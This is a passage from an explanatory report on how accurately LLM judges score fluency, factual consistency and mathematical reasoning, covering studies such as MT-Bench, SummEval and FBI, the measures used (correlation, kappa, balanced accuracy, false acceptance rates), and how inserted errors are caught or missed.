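# Why LLM judges assess fluency better than mathematical and logical reasoning, and how far this holds

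## What LLM judges do and how their accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to score, compare or accept text, usually another model's output. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, decide which answers to reward during training and check solutions, because human graders are slow and expensive. A common claim is that judges assess general qualities such as fluency well but miss wrong steps in mathematics, simple logical errors and solutions written to deceive. How far that is true depends on the model, the task and the measure of accuracy reported.

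*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, supports both halves of the claim. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and human raters which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 also judged answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each, and called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but the chatbots answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 calculated the subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), wrote that they add up to $295, and declared the second chatbot right. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without the chatbots' answers, it answered $280.

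### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge receives a prompt with a question, one or more answers to it, and instructions on what to assess and how to format the reply. It replies with a score or a verdict, often with a short explanation. Some prompts also include a rubric, a set of rules for what earns or loses marks.

In **single-answer scoring**, the judge scores one answer at a time. Under Zheng and colleagues' default prompt, it rates the answer from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of these six factors, so a judge can follow the instructions and still give a respectable score to a wrong answer that is detailed and well written. The method needs only one judgment per answer, but it may fail to distinguish between two answers of similar quality, and the scores can shift when developers replace the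 judge with a newer model.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges for this position bias. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 favoured neither position by more than half a percentage point, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose one position about 69% of the time. Researchers commonly run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

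The better of two answers may still be wrong. Swapping their order does not address this weakness, which matters more for reasoning. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two chatbots were told that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and were asked whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Both chatbots wrongly said that this was false, but GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and preferred the second for its clarity.

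**Reference-guided grading** gives the judge a correct answer or solution, so much of its work becomes comparison. With a reference, GPT-4 passed 3 wrong answers in the mathematics trials instead of 14, even though the reference was GPT-4's own answer, written before it saw the chatbots' attempts. The method requires a reference, but an open-ended question may have many good answers, and a new mathematical problem may have no known solution.

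The set-up also determines what counts as a missed error. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) showed judges good answers and deliberately damaged copies. They counted a miss in single-answer scoring when the damage left the score unchanged, in pairwise comparison when the judge did not prefer the original, and in reference-guided grading when the damaged copy received full marks. A judge that hardly ever gives full marks will have a low miss rate in reference-guided grading whether or not it notices the damage, so miss rates from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

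### Impressions and facts

For some criteria (the qualities a judge is asked to assess), readers' impressions are the standard. News summaries are a common test case. Li, Wu and colleagues use a collection of them called SummEval in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. SummEval defines a coherent summary as well-structured and organised, and a fluent one as free of formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences. If most experienced readers find a summary well organised, no further fact could prove them wrong.

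Whether a sum or an inference is correct doesn't depend on what raters prefer. If the books cost $280, the answer $295 is wrong even if every rater prefers it. *From Calculation to Adjudication*, by Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, points out that researchers have typically tested judges by correlation with human ratings on tasks such as summarisation and translation, but that in mathematics they can test the judge against a verified answer.

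The boundary between matters of judgment and matters of fact is not perfectly sharp. Spelling is part of fluency, but it can be objectively right or wrong. Li and colleagues found summaries with spelling mistakes that the models had flagged and the human experts had accepted. Because the experts' ratings were the standard, the models were counted as wrong. Grading proofs also involves some judgment, since graders who agree on the mathematics can still differ over how much detail a proof must include.

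When raters agree with one another only 81% of the time, some of their disagreement with a judge reflects their own differences, whereas disagreement on a matter of fact means someone is wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on both MT-Bench, the set of human preferences that Zheng and colleagues collected, and JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The judges matched the labels between 79% and 85% of the time on MT-Bench, and between 65% and 96% of the time on JudgeBench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, scored 84% on preferences and 66% on correctness, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 85% and 96%. Llama's scores fit the common claim that LLM judges assess fluency better than reasoning, but Claude's do not. Agreement with people's preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge checks facts.

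### Correlation and agreement

Researchers report the accuracy of judges in many ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists nine common measures, most of which are forms of correlation or agreement.

Correlation can be used when the judge and the human raters both give scores. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare only the order in which the scores place the texts. All three are unaffected by a constant difference between the two sets of scores, so a judge that gave every solution two marks more than an expert would correlate perfectly with the expert but might pass many solutions that the expert failed.

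Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human verdict or the known truth. It is easy to understand but misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the SummEval data, experts rated only 7.1% of summaries as poor in fluency, so a judge that approved every summary would agree with them 92.9% of the time. GPT-4 found just 43% of the summaries that the experts considered poor. A high agreement figure can therefore hide a failure to catch bad text when judging fluency as well as mathematics. A fair comparison has to apply the same measure to fluency and reasoning.

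The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), experts passed 34.1% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench and 21.6% of those in ProofBench. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts on 66% of the first set and 78% of the second.

One common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

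kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of that drop. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Their percentage also excludes pairs that the human raters called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them.

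Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad items. A judge that is right about 90% of correct solutions and 90% of flawed ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the solutions are flawed, 0.59 if one in ten is, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to kappa for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy*. They add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known, because the aim is then to match that answer, not another rater. Kappa remains a reasonable choice for fluency, where there is no true answer to match.

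### A worked example

Suppose a judge must accept or reject 100 solutions, 90 right and 10 wrong. It accepts 89 of the right ones and rejects 2 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right solutions | 89 | 1 |
| 10 wrong solutions | 8 | 2 |

- **Percentage agreement** is (89 + 2) / 100, or 91%.
- **The false acceptance rate**, the share of flawed solutions that the judge passes as correct, is 8 / 10, or 80%.
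- **The false rejection rate**, the share of correct solutions that the judge fails, is 1 / 90, or about 1%.
- **Balanced accuracy**, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed solutions rejected, is (98.9% + 20%) / 2, or about 59%.

A judge can have a high agreement figure even if it misses almost every error. In the example, nearly all of the 91% agreement comes from the right solutions. A judge that accepted every solution would reach 90% agreement, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. If the judge in the example graded 50 right and 50 wrong solutions and accepted each kind at the same rate as before, its agreement would drop to 59%.

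Choosing an LLM judge by percentage agreement can mean passing over the one that finds the most errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge feedback comments that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%, which gives about 82% agreement on the same mix.

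False acceptances also distort comparisons between the models under test. Collot and colleagues show that if a judge accepts a share *a* of correct solutions and has a false acceptance rate of *b*, a model that solves a share *x* of its problems will have a reported success rate of *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*). The difference between two models' reported success rates is therefore (*a* − *b*) times the true difference. In the worked example, *a* − *b* is 0.989 − 0.8, or 0.189. A model that solves 80% of its problems and one that solves 60% would appear to solve 95% and 91%, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to less than 4.

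In medical testing, *a* − *b* is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so both measures put judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for percentage accuracy. The argument assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's work. Jain and colleagues, whose correction method relies on this assumption, call it strong. It would fail if one model's mistakes were harder to spot than another's.

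Balanced accuracy, however, doesn't show whether a judge errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in model training, cites an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones on a different set. Their balanced accuracies are about 75% and 79%. The first judge would be more dangerous for checking a proof that others intend to build on, while the second would waste more good work. It is safer to look at the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately wherever researchers give both.

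These rates also require a division between pass and fail, so when graders award marks, researchers have to choose a pass mark. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof as correct only if human graders gave it 7 marks out of 7, while *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) sets the pass mark for university-level proofs at 0.9 out of 1. A stricter pass mark moves proofs with small gaps into the flawed group, and these are likely to be hard for a judge to catch.

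### Two opposite uses of "false positive"

Research papers on this subject use "false positive" and "false negative" in contradictory ways. Gonzalez and colleagues call a judge's acceptance of a flawed proof a false positive, as does *Checking the Checkers*. Naik and colleagues call the same mistake a false negative, as does *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). The first usage counts passing a proof as the positive result, while the second counts detecting a flaw as positive, just as a medical test is positive when it detects disease.

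Confusing the two conventions can reverse a conclusion. A false negative rate of 30% means that the judge rejects 30% of correct proofs under one convention and accepts 30% of incorrect ones under the other. Balanced accuracy is the same under both, but precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of actual positives that the judge identifies) are not. The rest of this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of "false positive" and "false negative".

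## Agreement with human ratings of fluency and other general qualities

The evidence that LLM judges assess fluency well comes mostly from studies in which people and models score the same texts. For SummEval, three summarisation experts rated news summaries by 23 older systems from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary is consistent if the source article supports every statement in it. Researchers can therefore use SummEval to compare how well an LLM judge agrees with the experts on fluency and on factual accuracy for the same summaries.

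### Early results

In 2023 Yang Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4 writes steps for assessing a criterion and then follows them to score a text. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024; NLG stands for natural language generation) applied a related procedure to SummEval. The judge analysed each summary before scoring it, and the researchers averaged 20 scores per summary. GPT-4's Pearson correlation with the experts was 0.62 for fluency, 0.57 for coherence, 0.59 for relevance and 0.75 for consistency. A correlation of 0.62 is far better than chance, but a linear prediction from GPT-4's scores would account for only about 38% of the variation in the experts' fluency ratings.

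GPT-3.5, an older model, agreed with human ratings least on fluency, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.57 for consistency. Its average correlation over the four criteria fell from 0.52 to 0.40 when it gave a score without any analysis.

Correlations are calculated over all summaries, but a developer may care mainly about the bad ones. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught 71% of the summaries with poor consistency but 43% of those with poor fluency. The gap was wider for Llama 3 70B, whose F1 score, averaged over acceptable and poor summaries, was 0.82 for consistency and 0.51 for fluency. Its consistency score matched GPT-4's, while its fluency score was barely above the 0.49 that untrained crowdworkers achieved.

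In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, covers translation, dialogue, summaries, toxicity and written solutions to reasoning problems. They gave 11 models the same instructions as the human raters where possible, and told the models not to explain their answers. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.35 on SummEval and 0.82 on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Among the six models that most reliably gave valid replies, correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.54 on SummEval and from 0.68 to 0.83 on GSM8K.

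This reverses the common claim, but it doesn't show that judging mathematics is easier in general, because the two datasets have different texts and raters, and grade-school problems are an easy test. On three other sets of reasoning problems, which involve reading comprehension and everyday inference, GPT-4o's correlations were between 0.49 and 0.57. Agreement was lower when the human raters had assigned solutions to categories instead of grading them on a scale, with GPT-4o's kappa at 0.59 on GSM8K and between 0.16 and 0.29 on the other three sets.

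Results for language quality were also mixed. On CoLA, a set of sentences that people marked as grammatically acceptable or not, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.34. On two sets of dialogue ratings, its correlations were only 0.22 and 0.26. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that models could reliably evaluate mathematical solutions and instruction following, but that developers should check a judge against human ratings for each new task.

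### Fluency and accuracy in the same study

*DETECT* (2025) found a similar pattern on a different task, in which three LLM judges and human graders rated simplified German texts. The judges' correlation with the graders was 0.77 for whether a text preserved the original meaning, 0.45 for fluency and 0.28 for simplicity.

| Study and judge | Measure | Fluency | Factual accuracy or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
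| Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Pearson correlation | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 | Pearson correlation | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4 | Share of poor summaries found | 43% | 71% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | Average F1 score | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| *DETECT*, three judges | Pearson correlation | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Fluency has the lower figure in every row, but these judges had the source text, so they could check accuracy by comparing two passages. That is closer to reference-guided grading than to checking a proof, where the judge has to work out for itself whether each step follows. The table is therefore evidence against the claim that judges assess fluency better than every kind of factual accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how well they assess long chains of reasoning.

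*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which examined ways of steering what a model writes, considered its judge's agreement with human raters sufficient for fluency but less satisfactory for instruction following. Much of the difference came from 176 texts that the judge rated one point higher than people did. For example, a model given the instruction "Explain a belief" had defined the word "belief". The judge rated this a good response, while the human raters thought it missed the point. The judge and the raters had interpreted the task differently, which is a separate problem from overlooking an error. Apart from this kind of case, agreement on instruction following was close to agreement on fluency.

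### How well people agree

Low agreement between LLM judges and humans on fluency may reflect the human ratings as much as the judges, because no judge can closely match raters who disagree with each other. The human graders in *DETECT* agreed much more about meaning than about fluency. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.78 for meaning and 0.38 for fluency. The judges' correlations with the human ratings were also lower for fluency.

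*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) found no agreement between human raters on fluency. Pairs of people rated 12 conversations between medical trainees and a simulated patient (an OSCE is a structured clinical examination). The intraclass correlation for fluency was −0.13, so ratings of the same conversation were no more alike than ratings of different ones. The judge's correlation with the average human fluency rating was 0.46, which could be chance with so few conversations. On a checklist of clinical skills, the judge agreed moderately with human evaluators over 67 conversations (intraclass correlation 0.41). Agreement rose to 0.85 in the simpler examination stations, where the trainee only had to talk to the patient, with no documents to analyse.

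Bavaresco and colleagues compared individual raters with the pooled ratings to estimate how well a person could do the judge's task. On news summaries from the NewsRoom collection, individual people reached 0.62 and GPT-4o reached 0.59. On recipes, GPT-4o reached 0.78 and a typical person 0.65, which is possible because a judge can be closer to the average opinion than any one rater is. On the two sets of dialogue ratings, people reached about 0.6 and GPT-4o about 0.25, so disagreement among the raters cannot explain the whole shortfall.

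Agreement also depends on whose ratings serve as the standard. All the models in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that also influence models, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. On SummEval, GPT-4 was closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were. Li and colleagues report that the experts agreed with 52% of GPT-4's verdicts that a summary had poor fluency, but with only 9% of the crowdworkers'.

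LLM judges can also agree with one another for reasons that people do not share. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges and three people rated English texts that models had translated into another language and back. The correlation averaged about 0.83 between two judges and about 0.65 between a judge and a person. *M-GATE* treats the three judges' average rating as a reliable stand-in for the human consensus, since averaging cancels the random errors of individual raters. But averaging does not cancel a bias that all three judges share, and agreement between the judges is not evidence that they lack one.

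### When nearly all the texts are fluent

Correlation depends on how much the texts differ. Suppose that a judge's score and a human score are each equal to a text's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated and equally large on average. The expected correlation is then:

correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of one point and the errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If the texts become more alike and the standard deviation of quality drops to a quarter of a point, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though the judge's errors are as large as before.

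Modern models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so a low correlation between a judge's fluency ratings and human ratings may show only that the texts differed little in fluency. Conversely, including many bad texts in the set can make a judge look good. This could partly explain the high correlations on GSM8K solutions, if those solutions ranged from perfect to hopeless.

A narrow range explains the gap within SummEval less convincingly. Summaries with poor consistency were almost as rare (9.6%) as those with poor fluency, yet GPT-4 did better on consistency. The comparison is imperfect, because a summary that contradicts its source may be more obviously bad than one with a clumsy sentence.

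Researchers can deliberately widen the range of scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of traits that models showed in 300 replies, chosen to include low, middling and high scores. Even so, correlations ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing models over many replies but unreliable on any single reply, which is what matters to someone checking whether a particular proof is correct.

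### Whether judges separate one criterion from another

A judge's correlation with human fluency ratings is informative only if the judge scored fluency and not some other quality. Hu and colleagues noticed two signs that judges mix criteria. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the intended one. Its scores for the four SummEval criteria were also much more closely correlated with each other than the experts' ratings were. GPT-4 matched the experts better overall but seemed to mix criteria even more.

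Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts, altered each in 18 ways, and had LLM judges rescore them on 11 criteria. Each alteration targeted one quality and was meant to leave unrelated qualities unchanged. Forty human annotators checked a sample, and when they were given detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

One alteration changed a summary that recommended a Samsung tablet over an Apple one so that it called Apple the best brand. Changes of this kind should lower the score for freedom from contradiction, and they lowered GPT-3.5's average by 3.68 points on a five-point scale. But they also lowered its average scores for grammar by 2.78 points and fluency by 2.80, although the sentences remained grammatical. Spelling mistakes also lowered the score for freedom from contradiction, by 1.22 points. Changing the order of the sentences,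 which the annotators agreed made a text less coherent, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15.

GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. More detailed definitions of the criteria made little difference, and telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought only slight, unstable improvements. The judges showed much the same pattern when the prompt gave no criterion, so Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default way of evaluating text that the instructions do not override.

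The SummEval judges' written explanations show the same confusion. Li and colleagues examined cases in which a panel of three strong judges did better than the best single judge. In some of these cases, a judge had lowered a summary's coherence score because of its capitalisation, or its fluency score because it contradicted the article, which the experts had not done. Li and colleagues conclude that asking for one overall rating is likely to work better than asking for separate ratings of fixed criteria.

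This makes the simple version of the claim hard to test with ratings. If factual errors lower a judge's fluency score, part of its disagreement with people about fluency comes from detecting those errors. The blending can also hide a weakness, because a judge may appear to assess factual consistency well when it is reacting to general untidiness in summaries that are also inaccurate.

Rating studies can show whether a judge puts texts in roughly the same order as people do and whether its average scores favour the same systems, but not whether it noticed a particular error, because a score doesn't include the reason for it. If an expert gives a summary 3 because of a wrong date, and a judge gives it 3 because of an awkward sentence, the study counts this as perfect agreement. A judge whose scores correlate well with people's can also still be badly wrong about some texts. In *DETECT*, human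 and LLM scores correlated strongly for the best texts, but people gave a distinct group of texts total scores below 20, while the judges gave them between 40 and 100.

Inserting a known error into a text allows a more precise test of a judge. When Hu and colleagues negated a statement that a man was going to call his friend, GPT-3.5's score for freedom from contradiction fell by only 0.61 points. The same judge responded strongly to a change in a tablet's brand, so its sensitivity to contradictions depended heavily on how they were worded.

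### Judging the quality of research proposals

A judge of general quality may have to decide whether a piece of work is worth doing, as well as whether it is fluent and coherent. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so they probably differed little in polish.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The judge has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

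Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. The other models scored as low as about 41% and were not clearly better than guessing. If the 92 pairs were independent, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

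Baig and colleagues calculated the human figure by comparing the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. They included only pairs in which somebody had thought one proposal was clearly better. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs when the pairs were not selected for confidence. The labels also record researchers' preferences, and the project they preferred may not be the one that would have produced the better result.

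Two weaknesses account for some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted each proposal. Under the rubric, they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, but when both proposals responded to the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this had driven 42% of their choices. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. As with fluency and factual accuracy on SummEval, a quality outside the stated criterion affected the result.

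Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, argued that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. One calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 had written little reasoning and had no web search. Another asked whether models would do better if they could debate the proposals with each other, as the researchers had.

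## Experiments that insert errors into good answers

In a much-cited study called FBI (finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist), Doddapaneni and colleagues inserted writing errors and reasoning errors into good answers. The LLM judges missed the writing errors more often, which is the opposite of the common claim.

### How the FBI study worked

The researchers took 500 prompts, mostly from public test sets, and sorted them into four kinds: long-form writing ("How can I improve my time management skills?"), factual questions, instructions with explicit requirements, and reasoning problems. The reasoning problems included some from GSM8K and some from MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers. The researchers checked a quarter of these answers and found most of them correct.

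GPT-4-Turbo then inserted errors of 22 specified types into the answers. One calculation error changed "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6", and one spelling error changed "toxicity" to "tocixity". Other changes put events in the wrong order, removed an important fact or replaced the formula for a circle's area with the one for its circumference.

Seventeen graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals, using software that highlighted the differences. They counted a change as an error only if they thought it should lower the answer's score, and they repaired alterations that had not worked. The final set of 2,400 altered answers contains 1,884 with errors and 516 with harmless changes. Some of the harmless changes were attempted errors that the students thought should not lower the score, and others were paraphrases.

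The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging. In single-answer scoring, a judge missed an error if it gave the damaged copy the same score as the original. In reference-guided grading, where the original answer was the reference, it missed the error if it gave the damaged copy full marks. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the original both times, so a tie or an inconsistent choice also counted as a miss.

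### Results for writing and reasoning

The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's results in six of the set-ups. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of errors missed, so lower is better. The last column shows the percentage of harmless changes that did not affect the score or verdict, so higher is better.

| Set-up | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
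| Single answer, score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Single answer, score and explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Single answer, explanation and rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Pairwise, with explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
| Pairwise, with a named criterion | 64 | 44 | 59 | 27 | 71 |
| Reference-guided | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

When GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers and explained its scores, it missed 57% of writing errors and 25% of reasoning errors. With a reference, it missed 26% and 4%. The other judges also missed more writing errors than reasoning errors. With the same single-answer prompt and without a reference, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 61% of writing errors and 41% of reasoning errors, and Claude 3 Opus missed 74% and 47%. The published rates for Llama 3 70B contain a mistake (some exceed 100%), but its raw counts give 77% and 65%. Prometheus 2, which the researchers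 tested only with a reference, missed 51% and 12%.

"Writing errors" covers very different kinds of damage, however, and GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates varied widely between them:

| Inserted error | Single answer with explanation | Pairwise with a named criterion | Reference-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Grammar | 57% | 63% | 11% |
| Order of events | 75% | 100% | 66% |
| Spelling | 80% | 89% | 14% |
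| Numbers copied wrongly from the question | 14% | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong units | 21% | 45% | 13% |
| Wrong formula | 22% | 27% | 1% |
| Wrong calculation | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44% | 23% | 1% |

GPT-4-Turbo was better at catching damage to coherence than wrong calculations, which fits the common claim that LLM judges assess fluency better than reasoning. But it was much worse at catching spelling and grammar mistakes than wrong calculations, which goes against that claim. When it scored one answer at a time, it missed wrong final answers that followed correct working almost twice as often as it missed wrong calculations.

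### Why spelling mistakes rarely cost a mark

A judge may detect a misspelling without counting it against the answer. In pairwise comparison with an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo consistently chose the correctly spelled answer in only 5 of 100 pairs. It rated 56 pairs equal, and in 38 its verdict depended on the order of the answers. When given a reference answer, it took marks off 86 of the 100 misspelled answers, deducting exactly one mark out of ten from 72 of them.

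In both set-ups, the prompt contained the original and the damaged copy. GPT-4-Turbo could therefore detect most of the misspellings, but it seldom preferred one answer because of them. General strictness does not explain the 86% result. A reference prompt tells the judge which version is right, which makes any difference look like a fault, but GPT-4-Turbo took marks off for far fewer of the harmless changes (37%).

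Gemini 1.5 Pro treated spelling differently. When given a reference answer, it gave full marks to about two-thirds of the misspelled answers but to only a third of the answers with harmless changes. A misspelled copy matches the reference except for the spelling errors, while a paraphrase differs throughout, so Gemini may have marked answers more on similarity to the reference than on correctness.

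A coarse scale can also hide small drops in quality. On a scale of 1 to 3, a good essay will probably get the same score with or without one misspelled word. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a related inconsistency, in which a judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one when it compares them directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested for similar conflicts by averaging two scores for each answer and checking whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. Conflicts were widespread, though less so for leading models such as GPT-5-Chat. The paper's explanation is that judges have a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a direct comparison gives them a concrete reference point. Coarse scales cannot fully explain the results for spelling, though, because GPT-4-Turbo did no better on misspellings in pairwise comparison, which uses no scale.

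The errors also differed in severity. One misspelled word leaves the rest of a long answer intact, while one wrong calculation can make the whole solution wrong. Doddapaneni and colleagues did not match writing and reasoning errors for severity, so the gap between 57% and 25% is not a comparison of the two abilities at equal difficulty. The gap is also consistent with the moderate correlations between LLM and human fluency ratings, because a judge can rank texts from clumsy to polished without noticing every misspelling.

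### Rubrics and harmless changes

When GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers, adding a rubric raised its miss rate from 57% to 85% for writing errors and from 25% to 33% for reasoning errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make an assessment more thorough without helping the judge detect subtle errors. In pairwise comparison, however, naming the criterion reduced misses.

The rubric looks better when the harmless changes are taken into account. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 29% of the answers with harmless changes and lowered its score for only 20% of the misspelled answers. Some of the score drops that seemed to show it catching errors may therefore have been ordinary variation.

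With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo changed the score for only 4% of the harmless edits but still lowered it for 67% of reasoning errors. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a figure like Youden's J, where higher is better. With the rubric, this figure rose from 46 to 63 points for reasoning but fell from 14 to 11 for writing. The calculation is rough because the study does not report separately for each kind of task how often harmless edits changed the score. Still, it suggests that the rubric made the judge less likely to change scores overall, and not simply worse at finding reasoning errors.

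The scoring scale probably contributed to the misses. The rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, while the plain prompt was adapted from Zheng and colleagues' ten-point prompt. When the researchers widened the rubric scale to five points, misses fell slightly.

A rubric can also fail because it has no criterion for the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single clinical errors of 13 types into medical answers by OpenAI's o3, and scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, whose rubrics clinicians wrote, the original scored higher in about 60% of pairs, counting each tie as half, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, increasing a dose a hundredfold did not appreciably change the score.

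Clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They largely agreed that wrong doses could do so, yet dosage errors were among those the rubrics detected least often. The judge graded each criterion in a separate request, so if no criterion mentioned the dose, a wrong dose could leave the score unchanged even when the judge followed the rubric perfectly.

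In a related test with another set of medical questions, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics in which most criteria concerned specific facts. When they removed those criteria, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. Naming the error type in the rubric also helped the judges, which then caught 91% of fabricated evidence. But they often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after their training data ended.

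### Errors that judges name but do not penalise

A judge's explanation sometimes mentions an error that its score does not reflect. To measure how often this happens, Doddapaneni and colleagues collected the cases where the answer with the inserted error scored as well as the original, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the judge's explanation reported any mistake.

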